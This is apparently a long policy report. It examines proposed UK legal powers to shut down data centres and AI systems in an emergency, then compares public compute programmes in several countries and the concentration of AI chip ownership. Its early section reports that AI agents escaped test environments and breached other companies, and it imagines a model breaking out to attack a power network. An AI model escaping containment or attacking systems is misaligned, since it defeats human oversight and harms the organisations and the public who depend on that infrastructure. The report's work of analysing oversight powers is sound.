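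In August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tabled their own version in the Lords. The text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Most of it copies NC12, but it would also place duties on "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. The company that runs a data centre may have no control over its customers' software, so the AI provider is more likely to be able to turn off one system and leave the rest running.

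The peers' version also partly closes the gap over unreleased models. An emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public could use it. A model that broke out of a company's test environment and attacked a power network would probably qualify as an emergency, but a training run that only looked dangerous still would not, because there would be no compromise yet.

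They also added prison terms of up to two years for the most serious cases, but did not renumber the references that follow the new subsection. The right to go to the High Court now depends on the use of "powers under subsection (6)", which covers prison terms and contains no powers to act. This is easy to fix, but it would be a bad error to leave in a law that somebody might have to use in a hurry.

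A Lords committee considered the Bill in early September. The timing helped Clement-Jones get attention, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently admitted that AI agents had escaped from test environments and breached other companies. ITPro reported that he called the power a "vital safety net". Peers don't vote in Grand Committee, so an amendment the government opposes makes no progress there. The list of remaining amendments published on 4 September starts at clause 37, after the point where the new clause would have gone.

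The Bill had still not passed on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's office promised another amendment, on reviewing whether the rules should cover government services. The summary of the Bill in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not include a shutdown power.

### The government's alternatives

Ministers are seeking powers that come fairly close to the "big red button" Sobel complains Britain lacks. The Bill already allowed them to give certain directions on national security grounds. In August, the cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, tabled a further set called vendor-related directions. Martin (2026) writes in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that these adapt the powers Britain used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks.

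These directions would let a minister tell an organisation to do, or not do, "a particular thing" if its use of a supplier's products could create a risk to national security. The listed examples include restricting the use of a service and disabling equipment. The supplier could be British or foreign. A minister could presumably use such a direction to make a data centre or an energy company stop using a particular AI model.

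The government's version is easier to trigger than NC12, since it requires neither a catastrophe nor an actual compromise. It does require the minister to consider the direction necessary and proportionate. NC12 contains neither test, although Ward told MPs that it "includes proportionality". NC12 is much more open, since it requires a report to Parliament within a week, whereas a minister giving a vendor-related direction could forbid the recipient to disclose it. Martin notes that the public notice would have to name only the company receiving the order, not the supplier.

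Vendor-related directions are also slow. The minister must normally consult the recipient and the supplier, and must allow a reasonable time to comply. Regulations must specify in advance who can receive a direction, and both Houses must approve those regulations. Under an urgent procedure, regulations can take effect immediately but lapse after 28 days unless both Houses agree. None of these provisions requires data centres to install shutdown equipment or anyone to practise using it.

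The clause that the government tabled in October addresses a different problem, how to find out what AI systems can do and why incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October and says that detailed regulations and an industry consultation will follow. According to Smith, if an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier under the Bill, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests itself, and could impose sanctions if it refused.

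In September Clement-Jones already had a similar clause, on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the AI Security Institute. Smith mainly objects that the government introduced its clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving perhaps one day for debate. She also worries that regulation will delay access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

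Inspection and shutdown powers would work better together than alone. Inspection cannot stop a system that is already causing harm, and a minister with only a shutdown power would often have to guess which system to turn off. Clement-Jones has proposed both powers, while the government's October clause covers only inspection and testing.

### The argument for a prepared shutdown

Supporters of NC12 argue first that an AI system could do serious damage within hours, while a new law takes months. Even the Bill's reporting rules give an operator a day to report an incident. The escapes of 2026 have made this worry plausible.

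It is a weaker argument for new legal powers than it looks, though, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property. With that Act and the Bill's directions, a determined minister could probably find a lawful way to close a data centre, but the operator would not have prepared for the order.

To shut down computing power, the state also needs a target it can reach. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel telling MPs that the government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain, and that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market. A data centre is hard to hide or move, but that does not settle whether controlling the hardware gives a government control of the AI.

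American officials can also order a company to withdraw a model, because most of the leading developers are American. Such an order can cut off users everywhere, without anyone needing to know which data centres are involved. US lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to ITPro, but the Trump administration had already restricted two models in June, when it imposed an export control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ward described the directive to MPs as a decision that nobody outside the United States should have access to them.

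Britain is in a weaker position. Smith points out that it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to an American company). For most frontier models, a British minister would be giving orders to a foreign firm. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, supports the shutdown power but told ITPro that dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because Civo sells an alternative to foreign providers, but the American directive in June is a good example of what he means.

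NC12 would add most to preparation, because it is much better to discover practical problems in a drill than in an emergency. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so cutting off the mains would not necessarily stop them. A single building may house many customers' machines, and the staff may not know which ones are running the AI system that worries the minister. An abrupt loss of power can also damage data.

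Ward argued that the cost would be minimal compared with the losses from a major cyber-attack. She may well be right about the equipment and the exercises, although she gave no figure. An actual shutdown would cost more because it would interrupt services, and how much more depends on which other customers use the data centre.

A system that lets a British minister turn off a data centre would also be an obvious target for a hostile state. In the same debate, the Labour MP Matt Western said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The safest design would probably use the secure channel to send a message to trained staff, who would check that it is genuine and then shut the machines down themselves. This is slower than a remote switch, but nobody could use it to turn off every data centre in the country at once. NC12 would allow either design,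 and the regulations ought to rule out the remote switch.

A shutdown power might also discourage companies from building data centres in Britain. If they built elsewhere and served British users over the internet, ministers would be unable to shut those data centres down. Nobody has shown that this would happen. A well-drafted emergency power is unlikely to matter as much to a company as the price of electricity, but an open-ended one might.

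### A system abroad, a hospital and a false alarm

NC12 would be almost useless against a harmful system running in another country, because it applies to data centres that the Bill regulates and to AI systems that those data centres use or deploy. Such a case is plausible. In November Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although the investigation was still going on. If the attackers were using a data centre abroad, NC12 would not have covered it.

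The Lords version deals slightly better with AI systems abroad. It would let a minister order the shutdown of any AI system available to a substantial number of people in Britain, and its wording doesn't clearly require the system to be in the country. A company with British offices and customers would have a reason to obey such an order, but a criminal group would not. Vendor-related directions could make essential services in Britain stop using a foreign model. That would help if the danger came from relying on the model, but not if the model were attacking those services from outside.

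If the system is in a British data centre that also holds hospital records, shutting the centre down could disrupt patient care. In 2024, criminals thousands of miles away encrypted the files of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for the NHS. The minister Ian Murray told MPs, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that London hospitals had to suspend blood transfusions and that the attack delayed 11,000 appointments. Closing a large data centre could disable the systems of several such suppliers at once.

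NC12 would let the minister turn off the AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running, but would not require this, even where it would work. The minister would not have to find out which essential services depended on the data centre, or warn them. A shutdown could itself cause "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services", one of the catastrophes the clause is meant to prevent. It might also disable tools that other organisations were using to defend themselves. Smith notes that AI is now essential for fixing security flaws as fast as attackers can find them.

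The requirement for regular exercises would help, since a realistic drill would show whether a hospital's systems could move to another site. The clause should also require operators to keep a current list of the essential services in each building, and ministers to try the narrowest shutdown that would work. The restart rules should let unaffected customers return before the investigation into the AI system is complete.

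A false alarm is harder to legislate for. The minister needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that there is an emergency, so an order could be lawful and still turn out to be wrong. In an emergency that is unavoidable, because waiting for certainty would often mean waiting until the damage was done. How much certainty to require depends on what a mistake would cost. On a simple calculation, a shutdown is worth ordering if

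p × L > C

where p is the probability that the emergency is real and the shutdown would stop it, L is the loss that it would prevent, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Say that the emergency would cost £5 billion and the shutdown £50 million. The minister should act if p is more than 1%. If the data centre serves hospitals and the true cost of closing it is £1 billion, the figure rises to 20%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody will have good estimates during an attack. But preparation matters a great deal for false alarms, because anything that makes a shutdown narrower or easier to reverse lowers C, and a minister can then justify acting on weaker evidence. NC12's definition of an emergency covers the likelihood of harm but not the harm a shutdown would cause, so a minister could meet the legal test even when closing the data centre would do more harm than good.

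A minister who closed a data centre by mistake would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, which is a real deterrent to careless use of the power. But because of the gap in the High Court provisions, an operator that obeyed the order promptly might get no compensation, even though the error was entirely the government's. An operator who knew this might well hesitate to comply. The expense of guaranteeing compensation to anyone who complies with a mistaken order would be small compared with the harm from that delay.

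### Burnham's guardrails and the letter on AI risk

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

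The compact would have four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the four mentions compute, chips or data centres. The third is close to the government's October clause, and the second to the Bill's reporting rules. The first is nearest to NC12, because stepping in requires the ability to stop a system that is going wrong. Burnham has not said who would stop it or how. A government that opposes a shutdown power at home may be thinking of controls that developers build into their own models, but a minister would then depend on the company whose system had failed.

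Burnham also asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. The Prime Minister's Office describes the letter in one sentence and does not say that it recommends anything about compute. The measures announced alongside the letter include a Cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences. Of the measures announced, only the Bill deals with data centres, through its security and reporting rules.

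The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those talks could address the case NC12 handles worst, a dangerous system running in another country. If governments agreed to shut down such systems at each other's request, their location would matter much less. The four guardrails do not include such an agreement, and Britain would find it awkward to ask for one while its own ministers had no prepared way to carry out a shutdown request.

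## How other governments provide compute and ration it

Britain buys a few large AI supercomputers and gives out time on them. The United States instead borrows most of its capacity from federal laboratories, universities and companies. The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with its member states, and India pays part of the bill when approved users rent private GPUs. Canada and China combine several methods. California has passed a law to create a public cloud but has no machines yet.

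### The United States and California

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026).

NAIRR mainly shares computers that belong to other organizations. The owners contribute computing time, and NSF matches researchers to it. NSF says there are more than 25 private partners, including the cloud company Voltage Park, which promised a million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

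In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner in Texas. The centre's tasks include coordinating the providers, building a single national portal and training users (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). It cannot spend the money on new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

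Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* estimates NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, less than a fifth of AIRR's 21 if both figures count the same low-precision operations, which they may not. Bruch reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators from all 50 states with AI resources in its first two and a half years, which is only about 30 a month. The bigger weakness is that NSF depends on its partners' goodwill. If a company wants its GPUs back for paying customers, the operations centre has no budget to replace them.

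SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, whose purposes include research that benefits the public (LegiScan's *CA SB53* has the text). The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California, according to the section that Counsel Stack reproduces. A consortium of 14 unpaid members is supposed to work out what the cluster will cost and who may use it, and to report by 1 January 2027.

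However, the consortium cannot form until the state legislature provides money. Legislators therefore have to start paying before they see the plan setting out the cluster's cost. They had not provided the money by about May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. Unless they have done so since, the report will probably be late.

### The EU's AI Factories and Gigafactories

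The EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. Centres called AI Factories each offer AI users time on one of these machines, along with training and technical help. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU, and participating countries provide most of the rest. There are 19 AI Factories in 16 member states, and EU Reporter puts the total commitment at over €2.6 billion.

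In January 2026 the EuroHPC network had 30,324 GPUs running and another 27,104 on the way, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Most of those on the way belong to JUPITER in Germany, which is now among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. The French machine Alice Recoque will not arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), although EuroHPC had listed it in July among the systems "already deployed".

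EuroHPC controls part of the time on each machine, and the host countries allocate the rest. It sets aside up to 30% of its share for industrial AI, free of charge for small firms (EuroHPC JU, 2025). If EuroHPC controls half of a machine's time, AI companies can get at most 15% of the total through this route.

Small companies get a quick decision. Beginners can have access within two working days, and the next level up, Fast Lane, offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months. It is first come, first served, with approval in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. Larger requests go through an evaluation.

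The Gigafactories would be much bigger, but none exists yet. EuroHPC opened the competition for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. All seven would have at least 600,000 chips in total, about ten times as many as EuroHPC had running or on the way in January.

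Companies would lead the building and operation of the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Governments would buy computing time in advance as an "anchor customer", which should help the builders raise private money, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The plan nominally totals €30 billion. Up to €10 billion of that would be public money, according to Kapoor's *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (2026), but Open Future found only about €1 billion in firm EU commitments, which member states are expected to match. Most of the remaining public money depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028 and that governments have not agreed.

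In November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for one of the two groups of bids to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed longer to commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners have 18 months from selection to start operating, so researchers may get none of this capacity until the second half of 2028.

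### India's subsidised pool

Private companies own almost all the GPUs in India's national pool. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion at the time), companies buy the chips and bid to supply them at a low hourly price. The government then pays part of the bill for users it approves. The pool had reached 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The government has also ordered its own machine, of about 1.1 exaFLOPS, for a government data centre in Delhi.

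GPU prices in India are very low. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) puts the average winning bid after three rounds at about ₹115 (roughly £1) an hour, and the price of an H100 at about ₹140 an hour. The usual subsidy then cuts these prices by up to 40%.

Even so, most of the pool has been idle. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs, and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. According to a letter to suppliers that the Economic Times obtained and the website veda.ng reproduces, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418.

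These figures suggest two problems. More than 20,000 GPUs had no user, because too few people applied or approvals took too long. Another 5,000 or so had users who weren't running them. Slow approval can't explain this second problem, but the user's share of the bill or the time it takes to start a project might.

Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) gives a higher figure of 15,114 GPUs "in use" in February, with just over 300 users. This figure is closer to the number of GPUs assigned than to the number running, so it probably counts all assigned GPUs, including any that users had not switched on.

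By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to a minister's reply in parliament reported by the news agency ANI in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). At full capacity, the March pool could supply that in ten days. But the total can't be complete, because Sarvam, a company building Indian language models, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which is 18 million GPU-hours by itself. The minister's figure presumably leaves out awards of that kind.

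Government bodies have been the largest group of users under the India AI Mission. They had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March, while start-ups and small firms had 46 and researchers had 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

In October a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government plans to encourage suppliers to sell their spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial rates. Yet it is also adding 10,000 GPUs, and this time it will buy five years of their output in advance. That comes to

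10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 5 years = 438 million GPU-hours

At the average bid of ₹115, the bill would be about ₹50 billion, nearly half of the Mission's budget, though a five-year price may well be lower. Under the new terms the state, rather than the suppliers, will lose money when a GPU stands idle. Officials say the change will help suppliers attract investors, but it is odd to make it when so much of the pool is unused, unless they expect demand to grow very quickly.

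### Canada and China

Canada announced its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, with up to C$2 billion over five years. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers and up to C$700 million is for companies that build or expand data centres. The remaining C$300 million helps small and medium-sized companies buy computing time. This fund repays up to two-thirds of what they spend on Canadian cloud services and up to half of what they spend on foreign ones.

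The first big award, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. The federal budget of November 2025 then promised about C$926 million for large public AI infrastructure, although the government had already set aside C$800 million of that. The large new public supercomputer was still a plan then. University researchers use existing national machines, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded non-profit, allocates time on them through an annual competition.

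In China, local governments have built many of the data centres. Davies and Vipra cite the country's municipally owned data centres as an example of decentralised provision, but doubt whether decentralisation can work at national scale with very large investments. Since 2022, a national plan called "East Data, West Computing" has steered new data centres towards eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity. The central government wants to connect the hubs in one network so that a company in Shanghai can easily rent machines in the west.

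Chinese cities also give out vouchers for rented computing time. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers in July 2025. Shenzhen's scheme offers up to 500 million yuan a year and pays up to half the cost of renting machines to train a model, or 60% for a start-up.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, and that officials were working with the state telecoms companies on a platform to sell the surplus. At the same time, American export rules were keeping the best chips out of the country. Spare capacity and a shortage of the best chips can coexist because an underused centre with older chips, far from its customers, is little help to a company that needs thousands of new ones in one place. The doubt about decentralisation therefore looks justified, at least for training large models.

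### Four ways to choose who gets the machines

All these programmes need a way to decide between applicants. They rely on some mixture of peer review, national missions, subsidised prices and vouchers.

EuroHPC allocates computing time for AI research through peer review, in which experts judge the scientific quality of each proposal. Grants range from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months (a node is one server, usually with several GPUs). The review takes a month from the cut-off date, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). Large conventional projects have only two cut-off dates a year, so a team that just misses one has to wait about six months for the next.

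Peer review is good at rejecting weak science, but it tends to favour people with an established record. India makes such a record a formal condition, which could exclude a young researcher with an excellent idea. Under IndiaAI's published rules, a researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers, each cited at least five times), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a journal with a high enough impact factor.

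In a national mission, the government decides what it wants and gives a lot of compute to the few teams most likely to produce it. India has chosen 20 proposals for foundation models (general-purpose models that other people can build on), and Sarvam has already released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. If the reports are right, Sarvam's grant was about twice as large as the grants to all 237 general projects combined. No number of small grants would have trained those models, but this approach depends heavily on officials picking the right companies.

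The terms of these awards are also unclear. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, foundation models get their compute free, but the figures for Sarvam on veda.ng show a subsidy of ₹987 million towards a bill of ₹2.47 billion, the standard 40%. That subsidy is reportedly a loan that could convert into a government stake of 1% or 2%.

A subsidised price leaves more of the decision to users, who have good reason not to ask for more than they need if they must pay 60% of the bill. But it also excludes people with good projects and no money. India's empty pool is some evidence of this, and so is the demand for public support among European firms. CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre, reports that a call for small companies working on generative AI reached its limit of 250 proposals in under 24 hours. The comparison is imperfect because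 the European scheme pays for more than computing time.

Vouchers let the recipient choose the supplier. The Takshashila Institution wants India to issue vouchers that work on any private cloud meeting open technical standards, on condition that users publish the resulting models and data. It complains that cheap compute under the present system has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one. Vouchers would get users onto machines faster, but the budget for them is also limited, so someone still has to decide who gets one, and the paperwork may just come earlier. Vouchers also buy less compute when GPU prices rise, whereas a government that owns a supercomputer has the same number of hours to give out.

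Some programmes approve small requests with almost no selection. India automatically approves requests from eligible applicants for under 5,000 GPU-hours, while Fast Lane provides up to 50,000 on a first-come, first-served basis. India's limit seems far too cautious when so many of the GPUs in its pool are idle.

### One university team in six systems

Suppose a university team needs 200,000 GPU-hours over six months to train a model that predicts the properties of molecules. That means running 46 GPUs day and night. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they would perform about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Renting the GPUs commercially at £2 per GPU-hour would cost £400,000. In Britain, the team would have to apply through AIRR's Open Access route.

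| Programme | How the team would apply | Time to a decision | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Request to the national pool | Monthly allocation rounds | Free |
| CalCompute (California) | No route yet | None | None |
| AI Factories (EU) | Peer review, AI for science | One month after the cut-off | Free |
| Digital Research Alliance (Canada) | Annual competition | Up to a year or more, depending on when the need arises | Free |
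| IndiaAI pool | Monthly committee | Two to six weeks | About ₹16.8 million |
| Shenzhen vouchers (China) | Application to the city | Varies | At least half the rental price |

The request for 200,000 GPU-hours fits the European scheme well. EuroHPC's GPU nodes have about four GPUs each, so the request comes to around 50,000 node-hours, near the middle of the permitted range. EuroHPC JU says companies can apply to the same call, so the team might have to compete with them as well as other universities.

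The United States has a precedent of exactly this size. According to Blockchain News, a NAIRR-supported team at the University of Michigan used 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a federal supercomputer, to build models of molecules. Polaris's older chips do perhaps a third as much work per hour as an H100, so a team whose estimate assumed H100s would need a larger grant there. If the team asked for H100s instead, it would use up a fifth of Voltage Park's donation, and NSF might reasonably prefer to support twenty smaller projects.

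The Canadian team's problem is timing. Its request, equivalent to 23 GPUs for a year, is not outlandish for a national competition, but a team that gets its idea just after the deadline has to wait for the next round. The team cannot use the fund that helps with cloud bills, because only companies are eligible.

India would answer quickly. Teams can apply from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes its list on the 10th of the next, according to IndiaAI. On H100s at ₹140 an hour, the full cost would be ₹28 million. With a 40% subsidy, the team would still have to pay ₹16.8 million, or roughly £140,000, and it would lose the award if it didn't start work within 30 days of approval. A university that needs its finance office to approve that much spending could easily miss the deadline. The team could ask for free compute by presenting its project as a national foundation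 model, but the government has chosen only 20 of those so far.

In Shenzhen, both universities and companies can apply for vouchers. At £2 an hour, the city would pay up to £200,000, and the team would have to find the other £200,000 and a supplier with suitable chips.

A team with no money of its own would do best in Europe, or in the United States if a partner had the right machine available. A team with a research budget and a deadline might well prefer India, where there are plenty of spare GPUs and the committee meets every month.

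## Does public compute counter the concentration of AI in a few companies?

A university team with a grant on AIRR or a EuroHPC machine gets its computing time without paying Amazon or Google for it. Many supporters of public compute hope for more than that. They want a counterweight to the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips. Their argument has four steps:

1. A few companies own most AI compute.
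2. Owning it gives them power over AI research and over the markets for AI products.
3. Private investment will not spread the compute more widely.
4. Governments can, by providing compute themselves.

There is good evidence for the claim about ownership. The claim about governments is much weaker, because public machines are so small by comparison.

### Who owns the chips

Five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier, according to *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech Liz Kendall gave in April as technology secretary. Kendall named no source, but her figures are close to those of Epoch AI, an AI research group. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If Kendall was using these estimates, the rise took nearly two years rather than one.

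Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them by starting from chipmakers' sales and identifying the buyers from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's methodology. To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 "H100-equivalents", according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The estimates leave out smuggled chips and are uncertain for some buyers, but an error of a few percentage points would not change the overall pattern of ownership.

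The five companies control the compute they use only in a loose sense. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Google and Meta are among both the biggest owners and the leading developers, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter mostly because they rent compute to others. Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, and some of it is used to select advertisements.

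Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the owners' percentage shares. A single owner of everything would score 10,000. Google holds around 25% of the compute sold since 2022, more than anyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. That leaves about 46% for the other four. If they have equal shares and every other owner is tiny, the score is

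25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

A less even split would give a higher concentration score, but the score could not pass about 1,700 while Google is the largest owner. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. By this measure, ownership of compute is less concentrated than "five companies control 70%" suggests. But some buyers have fewer choices than the score implies. Meta had no cloud business in early 2026, so customers could not rent from it, and only a few suppliers can offer tens of thousands of linked chips in one place.

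Ownership of AI supercomputers has shifted from the public sector to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 machines, found that companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and the true public share is probably lower because public owners publish more about their machines than companies do.

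Public capacity was growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by a factor of 2.7, according to Epoch AI. If both rates have held since March 2025, the public share is now about 8%. This figure is an extrapolation, and a couple of very large government machines would change it.

### What ownership lets a company do

Besiroglu and colleagues, whose work Pilz and colleagues cite, found that universities' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Lack of compute is fairly clearly one reason, though companies also pay researchers better and hold more data. Renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, costs more than most academics can afford, so they work on smaller models. Davies and Vipra add that ambitious researchers then leave for industry, which weakens universities' ability to check companies' claims about their own systems.

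The evidence on markets is more mixed. DeepMind gave access to compute as one reason for its sale to Google in 2014, according to an essay on British AI policy from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the big technology companies. The sale still matters to Britain. A 2023 count quoted in the essay put the country's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers at 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it.

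Anthropic became one of the leading AI developers while owning almost no chips, so a company doesn't have to own compute to compete. Its main suppliers include Amazon and Google, and it also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Google and SpaceX both compete with it in AI. Owners of compute will evidently sell to competitors at the right price, so their power over a company that can raise billions comes mostly from the terms of the contract. A university or small start-up lacks that bargaining power and may not be able to buy enough compute at a price it can afford.

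Private investment has so far concentrated ownership further. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect capital spending of more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment produces better AI, which attracts users and then more investment. Newer suppliers such as CoreWeave have grown quickly, but the five largest owners still increased their share.

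This concentration could change if AI spending stops paying off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that investors are nervous about this. A crash would put a lot of cheap computing capacity on the market, and different companies might buy it.

A better reason to doubt private supply is that some research, such as independent tests of a model's dangers or datasets that anyone can use, benefits people who never pay for it. Cloud companies have no reason to give computing time to such work, however many of them compete. This argument supports paying for particular kinds of research, but a government could accept it without believing that it can reduce market power.

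### Public machines beside private ones

According to Epoch AI, the largest private AI data centre it had observed by May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November the largest by power was a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computers alone can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is roughly 200 times what Isambard-AI draws.

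The public systems below are also measured in H100-equivalents. Each of Isambard-AI's chips is equivalent to about one H100. El Capitan, a US government machine, is the largest public system in Pilz and colleagues' data. It had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, which then had 200,000 H100-equivalents. The European figure counts every GPU as one H100, which overstates the performance of older GPUs.

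| System | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with Prometheus in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.7% |
| El Capitan, March 2025 | 44,000 | 6% |
| All EuroHPC machines, running or on the way in January 2026 | 57,000 | 8% |
| AIRR's target for 2030 | 114,000 | 15% |
| Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 100% |

If Britain meets its target, all of AIRR will have about a seventh of the compute that one company had at one site four years earlier. Epoch AI expects another Meta site, Hyperion, to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and AIRR's target is 3% of that.

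Europe's planned Gigafactories look more substantial. If each of their 600,000 chips is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, they would add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a serious addition to Europe's capacity. But companies will lead the sites, so much of that capacity will not be public compute in any useful sense.

The gap in money is even wider. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' latest guidance and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Taking the lower figure,

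$720 billion ÷ 365 = $1.97 billion a day

The UK's budget for public computing is up to £2 billion, which has to last until 2030. At $1.30 to the pound, it would cover about 32 hours of the companies' spending. Some of that spending goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but even if half of it did, the budget would cover less than three days of the rest.

To match one leading Meta site as it stood in May, a government would need 760,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues' projection for mid-2026 implies a hardware price of about $28,000 each, or $21 billion in total, before the building and the power supply. This is about sixteen times what Britain has set aside to expand AIRR. If the recent trend continued, the largest site would have twice as much computing power seven months later.

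Public compute near its present scale can therefore do little to change who owns the world's AI chips. To become a large owner, a government would have to spend tens of billions a year or take over the companies' own clusters.

### What a small machine can do

A machine that is tiny by Meta's standards can still be very useful. Davies and Vipra's interviewees were mostly thinking of researchers and start-ups that need a small group of GPUs for development work, along with software, training and help when a job fails. The university team in the previous section needed 46 GPUs for six months.

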